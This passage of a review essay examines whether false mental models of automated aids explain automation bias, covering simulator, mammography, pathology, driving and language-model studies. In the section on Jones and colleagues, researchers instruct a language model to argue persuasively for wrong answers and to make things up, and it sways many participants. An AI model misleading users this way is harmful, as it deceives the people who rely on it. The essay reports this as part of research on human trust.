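| What students reported | Correlation with missed events | Correlation with wrong directives followed |
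|---|---|---|
| How far the aid had made their responses more accurate | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| How often it failed to announce an event | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| How often its directives were wrong | −0.35 | −0.44 |

The middle row is not statistically significant, but the other two are. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors. According to the bottom row, students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors, but in the text Skitka says that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest. She seems to have read the estimated percentage of failures as a percentage of successes. Skitka calls the results "somewhat contradictory" because students who found the aid helpful made more errors. If the table is right, there is no contradiction, because students who thought better of the aid made more errors on every measure.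 She might have reversed the scores before calculating the correlations and then mislabelled the table, but a slip in the text seems more likely.

This is the experiment's best evidence that beliefs about the aid affected errors, but it is weaker than it looks because the errors may have shaped the beliefs. A student who notices that a directive contradicts a gauge avoids an error and learns that the aid was wrong, while one who obeys without checking the gauge makes the error and may never learn that the aid was wrong. At the end of the session, the first student will report more failures than the second, even if neither student's opinion of the aid affected how often they checked the gauges.

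Even if they did influence the errors, the beliefs weren't necessarily mistaken. The students as a group underrated the aid's reliability, so those who rated it higher would often have been closer to the truth. The belief that the aid improved accuracy was also broadly correct, as the totals for all 100 events show. A student could have judged the aid's average performance correctly without knowing which of its prompts to doubt. This would have been hard to learn, because Skitka spread the failures evenly across the types of event and over the eight trials. The aid therefore had no error boundary that a student could describe as, say, "it is unreliable about the map".

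### Did they look at the gauges?

The students who obeyed a wrong directive may have acted without checking the gauge, or they may have read it and decided to believe the aid instead. Jovchevski and colleagues base their classification on this difference. In "weak" automation bias, the operator follows an automated cue without consulting accessible evidence against it. In "strong" automation bias, the operator is aware of the evidence and follows the cue anyway. The difference matters for mental models because a person who has seen a contrary reading needs some reason to prefer the computer, such as an exaggerated view of its abilities, while a person who never looks needs no such reason.

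Skitka tried to separate the two possibilities with written scenarios in which nobody had to look for evidence. In the first, 70 students imagined flying an airliner and hearing a loud bang. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students confirmed that they understood what each source recommended, then made 18 choices between the engines. The stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied across the choices (50%, 80% or 90%), as did the distance to the nearest airport (close or far).

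Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. She had balanced the reliabilities, so students with no preference for either source should have averaged about zero. The group averaged 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. When the two were equally reliable, students showed no significant preference. In a second scenario, where a car's computer and gauges disagreed about its oil pressure and engine temperature, 69 other students averaged −0.01.

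No preference for the computer appeared in these scenarios, which suggests that the students in the flight simulator had not checked the gauges. If they had been reading the gauges and discounting them, the preference should have appeared here too. Skitka draws this conclusion and finds it encouraging, because getting people to notice a gauge should be easier than changing how they interpret it.

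In the airliner scenario, the averages hide the fact that some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. The most common scores were 0.33 and −0.33, which correspond to following the same source in 12 of the 18 choices. The students were also making hypothetical decisions with nothing else to do, whereas a pilot with an engine on fire would usually have other tasks.

A more serious difficulty is that the scenarios gave the students both the contrary evidence and the exact reliability of each source. Someone who blames automation bias on faulty mental models could reply that the preference for the computer disappeared because Skitka had corrected the students' beliefs. The scenarios alone cannot rule this out. But the students in the simulator already knew the gauges were always right, and they underrated the aid, so correcting their beliefs about its reliability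 would have raised their opinion of it.

### When shutting down is the safer mistake

Skitka had noticed another possible explanation for the commission errors. Automated aids usually recommend action, while the instruments that contradict them often indicate that none is needed. People who follow the aid may simply prefer to act when they are unsure.

She tested this in the car scenario and in a third one, in which 61 students played the shift supervisor at a nuclear power plant. For half of them, the computer called for an emergency shutdown of the reactor while the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating while the computer reported that all was well. The students again showed no overall preference for the computer, with an average of 0.04, but this average combined two opposite tendencies. They leaned towards the computer when it called for the shutdown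 (0.36 on average) and towards the gauges when the gauges showed overheating (−0.38). Both tendencies were stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity into the surrounding area. In the car scenario, students preferred to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood, but showed no clear preference if stopping meant being stranded in a dangerous one.

Skitka calls this an action bias and describes it as less rational than following the more reliable source. That judgement seems too harsh. Suppose that overheating is as likely as not before either source reports. A computer that is right 80% of the time then signals overheating, while gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong. If their errors are independent, the odds of overheating are 0.8 × 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.08 to 0.18, which is a probability of about 31%. The gauges are more likely to be right, but few people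 would want the supervisor to accept a 31% chance of a radioactive release to avoid cutting off some customers' electricity for a few hours. A supervisor who shuts down the reactor may have an accurate view of the computer and still follow it, because ignoring real overheating would be much worse than shutting down unnecessarily.

The same reasoning could apply to the cockpit fire alarm, although shutting down a healthy engine has its own dangers. An investigator who sees only that the pilot obeyed a false alarm can't tell whether she overestimated the alarm's reliability or thought that shutting down a healthy engine was a safer mistake than ignoring a real fire.

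Misplaced faith in computers still seems to have some effect. Jovchevski and colleagues describe later work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who believed computers were better decision-makers made more commission errors, but the relationship was fairly weak. In the group's earlier research, such beliefs had strongly predicted whether people followed a computer's recommendation against contrary information. Participants in that research had all the relevant information easily available, so they needed little vigilance. Skitka's group concluded that attention and effort matter more than beliefs about the computer's authority when the evidence is harder to obtain. If so, over-trust explains strong automation bias better than it explains weak automation bias.

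### Radiologists who distrust the tool

People whose job is to examine images might seem less likely to skip the evidence. In breast screening, expert readers examine X-ray images called mammograms and decide which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of the image that might be cancerous. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied how readers decide when CAD is wrong, beginning with 20 readers who examined 60 sets of mammograms.

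Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) look back on this research in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* and report that CAD helped some readers on some cases but caused other errors that might not have happened without it. Earlier studies had looked at the average effect and found CAD either beneficial or useless. Readers could make these errors even though they said they mistrusted the tool. When a cancer was difficult to detect, they could rely on the tool more than usual without coming to think it reliable. They may have done so because they were uncertain and had nothing better to use.

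Alberdi and colleagues also describe how an accurate mental model could lead to a missed cancer. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. The tool marks nine of those ten cases, but it also marks half of the 990 healthy women. That leaves 496 unmarked cases, one of which is a cancer. The chance of cancer is 1% before the reader sees the tool's output and about 0.2% if the tool has marked nothing. A reader who learns this from experience has an accurate model of the tool. If she then searches unmarked images less thoroughly, she will have more time for the marked ones, but she will be more likely to miss the one cancer that the tool missed.

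The tool can also change how suspicious a feature must look before the reader acts on it. Screening programmes cannot recall everyone, so a reader who recalls more patients because of the tool's prompts may become stricter about features it did not mark. Alberdi and colleagues point out that she may overcompensate and dismiss a cancer she would have acted on without the tool, even if she finds more cancers in total.

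Readers can also make errors without following the tool. They may dismiss a correct mark along with a cluster of obviously false ones around it, and examining false marks takes time away from the rest of the image. Readers can therefore do worse with the tool even when it marks the cancer correctly, and greater distrust would add to the problem.

Readers could also misunderstand what the tool was for. Its designers intended the marks to direct attention, not to help with diagnosis. Under the screening procedure, readers who had decided to recall a woman were not supposed to change their minds after seeing the tool's output. A reader who cancelled a recall because the tool had marked nothing was therefore using it for diagnosis. That reader may have misunderstood the tool's purpose, but may equally have known the rule and thought the missing mark was useful evidence anyway, which the example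 above shows it could be.

### Pathologists in a hurry

In a more recent experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the estimates after a two-week break with an AI system's predictions. In each round they judged half the images under time pressure.

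The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but it also led them to replace correct estimates with wrong ones at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range that a 2012 review found in other areas of medicine. The rate is an imperfect measure of the AI's influence because some of these reversals might have happened without it. The experts always worked alone first, and an expert's second estimate may differ from the first even without advice.

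To see how strongly the AI influenced the final estimates, Rosbach and colleagues modelled each one as a weighted average of the expert's original estimate and the AI's prediction. Earlier research on advice uses a simpler measure of the same idea, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI predicts 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight she gives the AI's prediction is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. In the experiment, the AI's prediction had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency for judgements to shift towards information seen earlier. But they also note that moving about halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational, and that people usually move only about 30% of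 the way. Pathologists who give the AI nearly equal weight may therefore be using it sensibly on average, even though doing so moves them towards its answer when it is wrong.

Time pressure made the errors resulting from the reversals larger, though it did not make the reversals more frequent. The pathologists also relied on the AI more when they had less time. A fixed misunderstanding of the AI's abilities cannot explain this difference, because the same people were using the same AI. A simpler explanation is that they had less time to examine the images. A pathologist may be right to rely on the AI more when her own estimate is rushed.

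Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts with more professional experience, and those who were more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. This does not show that understanding the AI better prevents automation bias, because an experienced pathologist knows more about tissue, not necessarily about the AI. She may rely on it less because her own judgement is better. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and others in which wrong AI recommendations reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

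### Does knowing about AI help?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined knowledge of AI more directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task in a national security setting, with advice from a human or an AI. The people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to an algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

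These results give some experimental support to the claim by Kahn and colleagues that users' misunderstanding contributes to harm, but the people who knew least about AI did not rely on it most. The people most at risk seem to have been those who knew enough to be comfortable with AI but not enough to be wary of it. Those who knew least resemble Norman's calculator users, who were cautious because they knew how little they understood.

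The experiment does not show that learning about AI would make someone less biased. Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign people's level of AI knowledge, and those who know a lot may also differ in education or in how carefully they approach a task. General knowledge of AI also differs from a mental model of a particular system. A software engineer who can explain how image recognition works may not know that the system in front of her confuses two types of aircraft in poor light.

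In real military decisions, the person who approves an AI system's output may have almost no time to examine it, which the experiment does not capture. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, an AI system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli military during the war in Gaza. Reports suggest that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target before approving it, and one writer described this in 2025 as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues disagree, arguing that if the analysts did not have enough time to verify a target or to act on what they found, the fault lies in the wrongful use of the system and not in the analysts' bias. Even an analyst who knew Lavender's exact error rate could not have done much with that knowledge in a few seconds.

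### Which false beliefs could explain the errors?

Among the mental-model errors that might explain automation bias, the evidence is strongest against the most obvious one, overestimating how often the automation is right. Skitka's students made their errors even though they underrated the aid, and the mammogram readers made theirs even though they distrusted the tool. Overestimating a system probably does lead some people to follow it, especially when they can see that other evidence disagrees. But automation bias can occur without it, and Skitka's correlations don't show how often it contributes.

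Confusion about who was supposed to check is also a poor explanation for the student experiments. In another experiment in the same series, Skitka told some students that they had to verify every directive and others only that they could. The students who had to verify did not follow significantly fewer wrong directives. Such confusion is more plausible with CAD, because readers could give the tool a diagnostic role that its designers had not intended, though they might have done so knowingly.

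The pilots who remembered a second sign of fire had the clearest false belief, but it was about the state of the engine at that moment, and the false alarm may have caused it. If so, the belief was a step between the alarm and the shutdown. It does not show that the pilots had misunderstood the automation before the alarm went off.

The least tested explanation is that people don't know where a system fails. Skitka's experiment could not test this because the aid's failures followed no pattern the students could have learned. Research on mammograms and tissue images has focused mainly on trust, experience, confidence and time. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving the people who read these images the kind of prediction test described earlier before they start work, then checking whether those who predict the tool's failures well are also better at catching them.

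## How does a wrong picture of a system's abilities turn into too much trust?

On average, Skitka's students did not over-trust their aid, but some people do overrate the systems they use. According to the usual explanation, they then trust the system too much and so rely on it when they should not. Either of these steps can fail without the other, and few experiments measure both.

### From belief to trust, and from trust to reliance

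Many later researchers use the account in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) to explain how beliefs about a system lead people to rely on it. The paper defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help you achieve your goals when you are uncertain of the outcome and have something to lose. It places trust in a chain borrowed from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. A driver might believe that her car has always braked in time, feel that she can count on it (trust), intend to leave the braking to it, and then keep her foot off the pedal (reliance).

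Reliance depends on more than trust. Operators who trust an automated system may still not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Their workload and their confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on it. Lee and See object to defining trust as a behaviour because a researcher who does so can mistake the effects of a heavy workload for the effects of trust. Most recent experiments avoid this by measuring both trust and behaviour. All 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured what people did with the advice, and 20 also collected subjective ratings.

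Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system has done and how reliably, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. A mistake about any of them can raise trust too far. A truck driver may trust her navigation aid because it was right for years, even though the roads have since changed. She may think it receives live reports of road closures when it doesn't, or assume its designers built it for trucks when they built it for cars. According to Lee and See, trust tends to be stable when it rests on several kinds of information and can be volatile when it rests on only one.

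They also argue that trust guides people most when a system is too complex to understand completely. If so, people who trust a system usually have an incomplete mental model of it, and that incompleteness cannot by itself explain why someone trusts too much. Over-trust requires a more specific mistake that makes the operator overestimate the system.

Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its resolution and specificity as well as its calibration, which is the match between trust and ability. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's ability changes. Someone who trusts an aid that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, though by luck their trust will be well calibrated for some aid in between. Trust is functionally specific if it differs between the parts of a system that work well and the parts that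 don't, and temporally specific if it follows changes in the system's ability from one moment or situation to the next. Operators can have specific trust if they know the system's error boundary, but knowing only its average accuracy isn't enough.

Over-trust also differs from a trusting disposition. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used the complacency questionnaire described earlier. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on the questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Prinzel's group later found the opposite, which is also what the questionnaire's name would lead readers to expect. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people adjust their trust more readily to what a system can do. Because the results conflict, the questionnaire is a poor guide to who will over-trust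 a particular machine.

### When is a check worth making?

How much harm a false belief does depends on what errors and checks cost. Suppose that a check catches every error. An operator who wants to keep her total costs down should check when

believed chance of error × cost of an accepted error > cost of checking

Suppose an aid is right 94% of the time, checking its output carries a loss of 1, and accepting an error carries a loss of 50. An operator who believes the aid is right 99% of the time expects to lose 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 per case by accepting its output. That is less than the loss from checking, so she doesn't check. Her true expected loss is 0.06 × 50 = 3 per case, three times the loss from checking.

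Her mistake is harmful because it puts her estimate of the aid's error rate below the threshold for checking. With these costs, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. An operator who believes that the aid is right 97% of the time also over-trusts it, but she expects to lose 1.5 per case if she does not check, so she checks everything, just as she would if she knew the true error rate. If a check cost 4, even an operator with a perfectly accurate belief would do better to accept everything. Over-trust can therefore be harmless, and an operator can skip checks without over-trusting the aid.

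Now suppose all the errors fall in one recognisable tenth of the cases. The aid is wrong 60% of the time in that tenth and never wrong elsewhere, so it is still right 94% of the time overall.

| What the operator believes | What she checks | Cost of checks per case | Cost of errors per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aid is right 99% of the time | Nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The aid is right 94% of the time | Everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
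| All its errors fall in the tenth where they really do fall | That tenth | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All its errors fall in some other tenth | The wrong tenth | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |

Correcting the operator's belief about the aid's average accuracy saves her 2 per case, and teaching her the error boundary saves another 0.9. An operator who is confident about the wrong boundary does slightly worse than one who never checks, even if she knows the aid's average accuracy exactly.

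Checking also teaches the operator how good the aid is, a benefit the rule leaves out. If errors are found only through checks, the operator who believes the aid is right 99% of the time never checks and never learns that she is wrong. The one who believes it is right 97% of the time checks every case, finds about six errors in the first hundred, and can correct her estimate. A large overestimate of a system can therefore last longer than a small one. In practice, many errors surface without a check, as when a navigation aid directs a driver into a field, but errors often surface late or not at all.

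### Learning where an aid goes wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game with almost this structure. Online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They could accept a recommendation from an AI called Marvin or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is wrong, accepting earns 4(1 − *p*) − 16*p* = 4 − 20*p* cents on average, so accepting beats pressing the button only when *p* is below 20%. The researchers randomly generated the rule for what counted as defective, so workers could not get better at judging the objects and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed.

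The workers received feedback after every decision, and on average they moved closer to perfect play as the rounds went on. The record of one worker, whose Marvin always failed on small circles, illustrates how uneven the learning was. After an expensive mistake, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its answers on small blue ones. The worker eventually learned about the blue circles, then made another mistake on a red one, and only after that overrode Marvin on all small circles. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

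Bansal and colleagues then varied the error boundary. Workers earned more when they could describe the boundary with one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they needed two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible boundaries to consider. They could still learn a boundary inside which Marvin failed only 85% or 70% of the time, as long as it never failed outside the boundary. But when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside it, workers hardly improved, and only about half made the best choice.

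The payoffs may have contributed to that last result. When Marvin had a 15% chance of error outside the boundary, accepting its answer there earned only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it never failed there. Workers in this condition had less to gain from learning the boundary, and the occasional 16-cent loss would have made accepting look worse than it was.

The experimenters changed the boundary but kept the game the same, so they could show that people decide better when an aid's failures are easy to learn. However, they inferred the workers' mental models from their choices and did not ask them to predict Marvin's errors. They also excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, but some of those excluded may have tried and failed to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI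 errors, so there are few similar results to compare with these.

In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions using machine-translated speech and examined how well they could predict where the translation was wrong. People improved with practice, especially if they knew some of the source language, but they relied mainly on surface signs of error, such as garbled sentences. A fluent mistranslation may show no such signs, so a user who has learned to look for them could trust it more than she would have before practising.

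### High expectations and first mistakes

Most people have some opinion of an automated aid before they use it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain at a US Army base, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. A program called a contrast detector also gave an answer. In one experiment, the students saw the detector's answer before giving their own, and had been told that it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. They were more likely to err by following a wrong answer (0.27 on the experimenters' measure of error) than by rejecting a correct one (0.13), whichever accuracy figure they had been given.

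In other experiments the students answered first and then saw the detector's answer. At the end, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly selected photographs, with each correct answer earning 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Of those who had just learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. Nearly a quarter of the participants explained that they trusted the detector less than they trusted themselves.

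Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of events, since students can use the detector's verdict as a shortcut only if they see it before answering. They rightly call this evidence indirect, because the experiments also differed in what they measured. One measured answers to individual photographs, and the other measured a single choice about payment. In both, accurate information about reliability had less influence than we would expect from the two-step explanation. Even with a correct belief about the detector and money at stake, a student could still prefer her own less accurate judgement.

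The same research group reported in 2002 that students expected an automated aid to do better than a human helper, but were more likely to disregard useful advice from the aid than from the human. Dzindolet's group suggested that people expect a person to make a few mistakes but expect automation to be nearly perfect, so they take its mistakes as a sign that something is badly wrong. An inflated belief about a system could therefore lead an operator to trust it too much at first and too little once the operator has seen it make mistakes.

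In an early study, John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days, with pumps and a heater they could control by hand or leave to automation. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) recount in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that participants' trust rose gradually while the pumps worked and dropped sharply when one failed on trials 26 and 40. Yet according to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants seldom changed which parts of the plant they left to automation during a session, even after a failure, so their reliance changed much less than their trust ratings did.

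Yang and colleagues tracked how much 75 adults trusted an aid over 40 trials of a memory task. On each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen earlier, received the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Trust fell more after the aid failed than it rose after the aid succeeded.

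A sensible learner would show much the same difference, so it need not mean that people are unfair to machines. Suppose someone has seen an aid succeed nine times and fail once, and so estimates its reliability at 9/10, or 90%. Another success raises the estimate to 10/11, or about 91%, while a failure lowers it to 9/11, or about 82%, so the fall is nine times as large as the rise. If the person had instead seen five successes and five failures, one more failure would lower the estimate only from 50% to about 45%. A failure therefore reduces trust more when expectations are high, even if the person weighs the evidence correctly.

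Yang and colleagues also found that when the aid was wrong, participants lost more trust in it if their own final answer was wrong too. This is harder to defend as good reasoning, because the aid had performed no worse. When the aid was right, trust rose more if the participant had initially chosen the wrong picture, which is reasonable if people are judging how useful the aid is to them. Because the experimenters controlled how often the aid was right, the general effect of its successes and failures on trust is causal. The finer comparisons are correlational, since they depend on whether participants remembered the pictures or took the advice, which the experimenters did not control.

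### Drivers who were watching the road

A driver may not see her car's automation fail until the failure puts her in danger. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments with highly reliable but imperfect automation. After half an hour of driving, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders to supervise had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it, despite the reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities.

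These drivers were looking at the obstacle when they hit it, so the crashes are some of the best evidence that wrong expectations can do harm on their own. A driver looking at her phone, by contrast, can crash without any false belief about the car. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had not understood the need to act. Instructions had apparently not prepared them to do so, perhaps because they had since spent half an hour in a car that drove without their help.

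The crash figures do not rule out other explanations. A driver can look at an object without realising in time that it is stationary, or realise it and freeze. Some drivers who encountered the garbage bag may have thought, perhaps rightly, that running over it was safer than swerving. A stronger test would give drivers different expectations of the same car. NHTSA (2018), the US road safety regulator, presented a plan for a similar experiment that varied expectations independently of what the vehicle could do. It noted that drivers also form expectations before trying the technology, from sources such as news reports and blogs.

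A product's name can also mislead people about what the system can do. For *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five driver-assistance systems, giving them the name of each system but not the make of car. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. The word "Autopilot" may not explain the whole difference, because many of the drivers must have heard of the system already, and what they had read about Tesla could have affected their answers as much as the word did. Using an invented name would have avoided this problem. The survey also recorded what drivers believed was safe, not what they did on the road.

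### What people think language models know

Users of language models often have even less to go on, since they tend to ask about things they do not know. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the models' default explanations. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when those answers were no more accurate.

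Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations, so their study provides experimental evidence that the form of an explanation changes people's beliefs about accuracy. Users wrongly took length as a sign of knowledge. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence narrowed the gap. Models have since improved, so the gap may be a different size today.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to such answers over repeated conversations. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and let it make things up. For the first four questions, it argued for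 the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model's arguments always supported a wrong answer.

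| Experiment and fifth question | Did participants learn the right answers as they went? | Persuaded by a model that had always been right | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The model's record made a difference only when participants could see it. Without feedback, they followed a model that had misled them four times in a row about as often as one that had never misled them; the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. The third experiment provides the strongest evidence because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned participants both to a good or bad model and to feedback or no feedback.

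People could be slow to learn even with feedback. In the first experiment, most participants accepted a model's fifth answer after its first four had all been wrong. On questions with two options, anyone who took that record at face value should have picked the option the model did not recommend.

Jones and colleagues found that reliance usually began high and fell, but this does not necessarily mean that people arrive with an exaggerated belief in AI and lose it only when they see mistakes. In the fourth experiment, which compared language models with human advisors, participants who disagreed with the advisor on the first question switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was a model and 50% if it was a person. Nobody had told them which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those with a model later guessed correctly.

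The third experiment suggests that much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. Some participants received only a one-line message, labelled as coming from "The LLM Assistant", that stated the supposedly correct answer. Without feedback, this persuaded 16% to 19% of them on the fifth question, compared with 38% to 48% after a conversation. If people had simply assumed that AI is usually right, the one-line message should have persuaded more of them. Many seem to have found the model's arguments convincing, much as Steyvers' participants did with long explanations. Giving way was sometimes reasonable, since participants were right on only about half of the 30 questions despite an average confidence of around 64%.

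Visible errors therefore reduce reliance, but Jones and colleagues' experiments show less clearly whether they do so by changing people's beliefs about the model. Participants rated the model's accuracy only at the end, when their own decisions could have influenced their ratings. In the second experiment, where they had no feedback, participants said that the always-wrong model made more mistakes than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally.

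Participants who learned that a model was unreliable had little idea why. Those who received feedback on the always-wrong model rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely. In Lee and See's terms, they had learned about the model's performance but not its purpose. The reason would matter when deciding whether to trust the model on another subject, because a model that makes honest mistakes about physics may still give good advice there, while one instructed to mislead may not.

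People with relevant knowledge had some protection even without feedback. Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments and estimated that a language model would persuade 82% of people who had the right answer and were 50% confident in it, but 60% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence reduced persuasion much less when people had the wrong answer. The people hardest to mislead were confident because they knew something about the question, and they could use that knowledge to judge the argument without knowing the model's track record.

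## Do operators hand over responsibility because they misunderstand the system?

An operator can trust a system exactly as much as it deserves and still leave her part of the job to it. People then say she has handed over responsibility, but they may mean several things by "responsibility". Suppose an inspector in a factory checks circuit boards after a robot has checked them, and both miss a cracked board. Her causal contribution is the difference her checking made, or could have made, to whether the board left the factory. Her assigned role is what her employer told her to do. Her felt responsibility is how far she regards finding cracks as up to her. Other people assign blame or legal liability afterwards, so neither is good evidence of her state of mind at the time.

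Her role, her causal contribution and her feeling of responsibility don't always match. If the crack was too fine for anyone to see, she contributed nothing to the failure, though finding cracks was her job and she may feel terrible about it. She can also be mistaken about her role or her causal contribution. A feeling of responsibility isn't true or false in the same way, but it may rest on a false belief. For example, she may care less about cracks because she thinks the robot's check is final, when the factory treats hers as final.

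### Sharing a job with another person

Social loafing is when someone puts less effort into a task in a group than they would alone. Diffusion of responsibility is one possible reason. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment by Alnuaimi and colleagues in which 140 people in 32 teams did a brainstorming task. Diffusion of responsibility partly accounted for the effect of team size and geographical spread on loafing.

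People can also loaf without feeling less responsible. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams argued in 1993 that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to help bring about something they value. If 10% of boards are defective, an inspector working alone can expect 20 defects in every 200 boards. If a colleague has already caught 95% of them, she can expect only one. She then has a reason to look less hard, even though she judges her colleague accurately.

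Several experiments have tested for loafing among people who supervise automation. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment by Domeinski and colleagues in which people monitored an automated process, either alone or believing that a crewmate was monitoring it too. Those who believed they had a crewmate cross-checked the automation less and ran a higher risk of missing its failures. Because the crewmate was a person and the automation was what they were both meant to monitor, the experiment is evidence of loafing between people, not of loafing with a machine.

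Cymek, Jahn and Manzey repeated the comparison with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. One of the participants' three tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw readings. The experimenters told some participants that the person at the next workstation was making the same checks and that only the team's result would count. Participants who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and those with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. They would have covered about 137 if each had checked as often as the people working alone, and independently of the other.

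The people with partners seem to have understood their role. On a four-point scale, they gave a median rating of 1.5 to the statement that they were solely responsible for the monitoring, compared with 4 among those working alone. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how liable or motivated they felt. Some participants may have been reluctant to admit that they cared less. But checking less also made sense under the rules, because a check by either partner counted for both.

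Sharing the monitoring with someone else harms performance less when people expect feedback on their own work. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found that people with a crewmate checked less and missed unexpected failures more often than people working alone. The effect shrank when participants expected the experimenters to track their individual performance and tell them the results. Dietlind Cymek found a larger benefit in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. Those who expected feedback did about as well as people working alone.

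The promise of feedback changed only what would happen to a person who did not check. It gave nobody new information about how the automation worked or how often it failed. So when the other agent is human, people who leave work undone can have the same understanding of the system as people who do it.

### When the partner is a robot

Linda Onnasch and Theodoros Panayotidis tested in 2020 whether people loaf more or less with a robot partner than with a human one. People might loaf less with a robot because nobody expects it to care whether the job gets done, or more because it will not resent a lazy colleague. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls, alone or with a human or robot partner. They worked equally quickly and accurately in every condition, although those with the robot tended to report the least effort.

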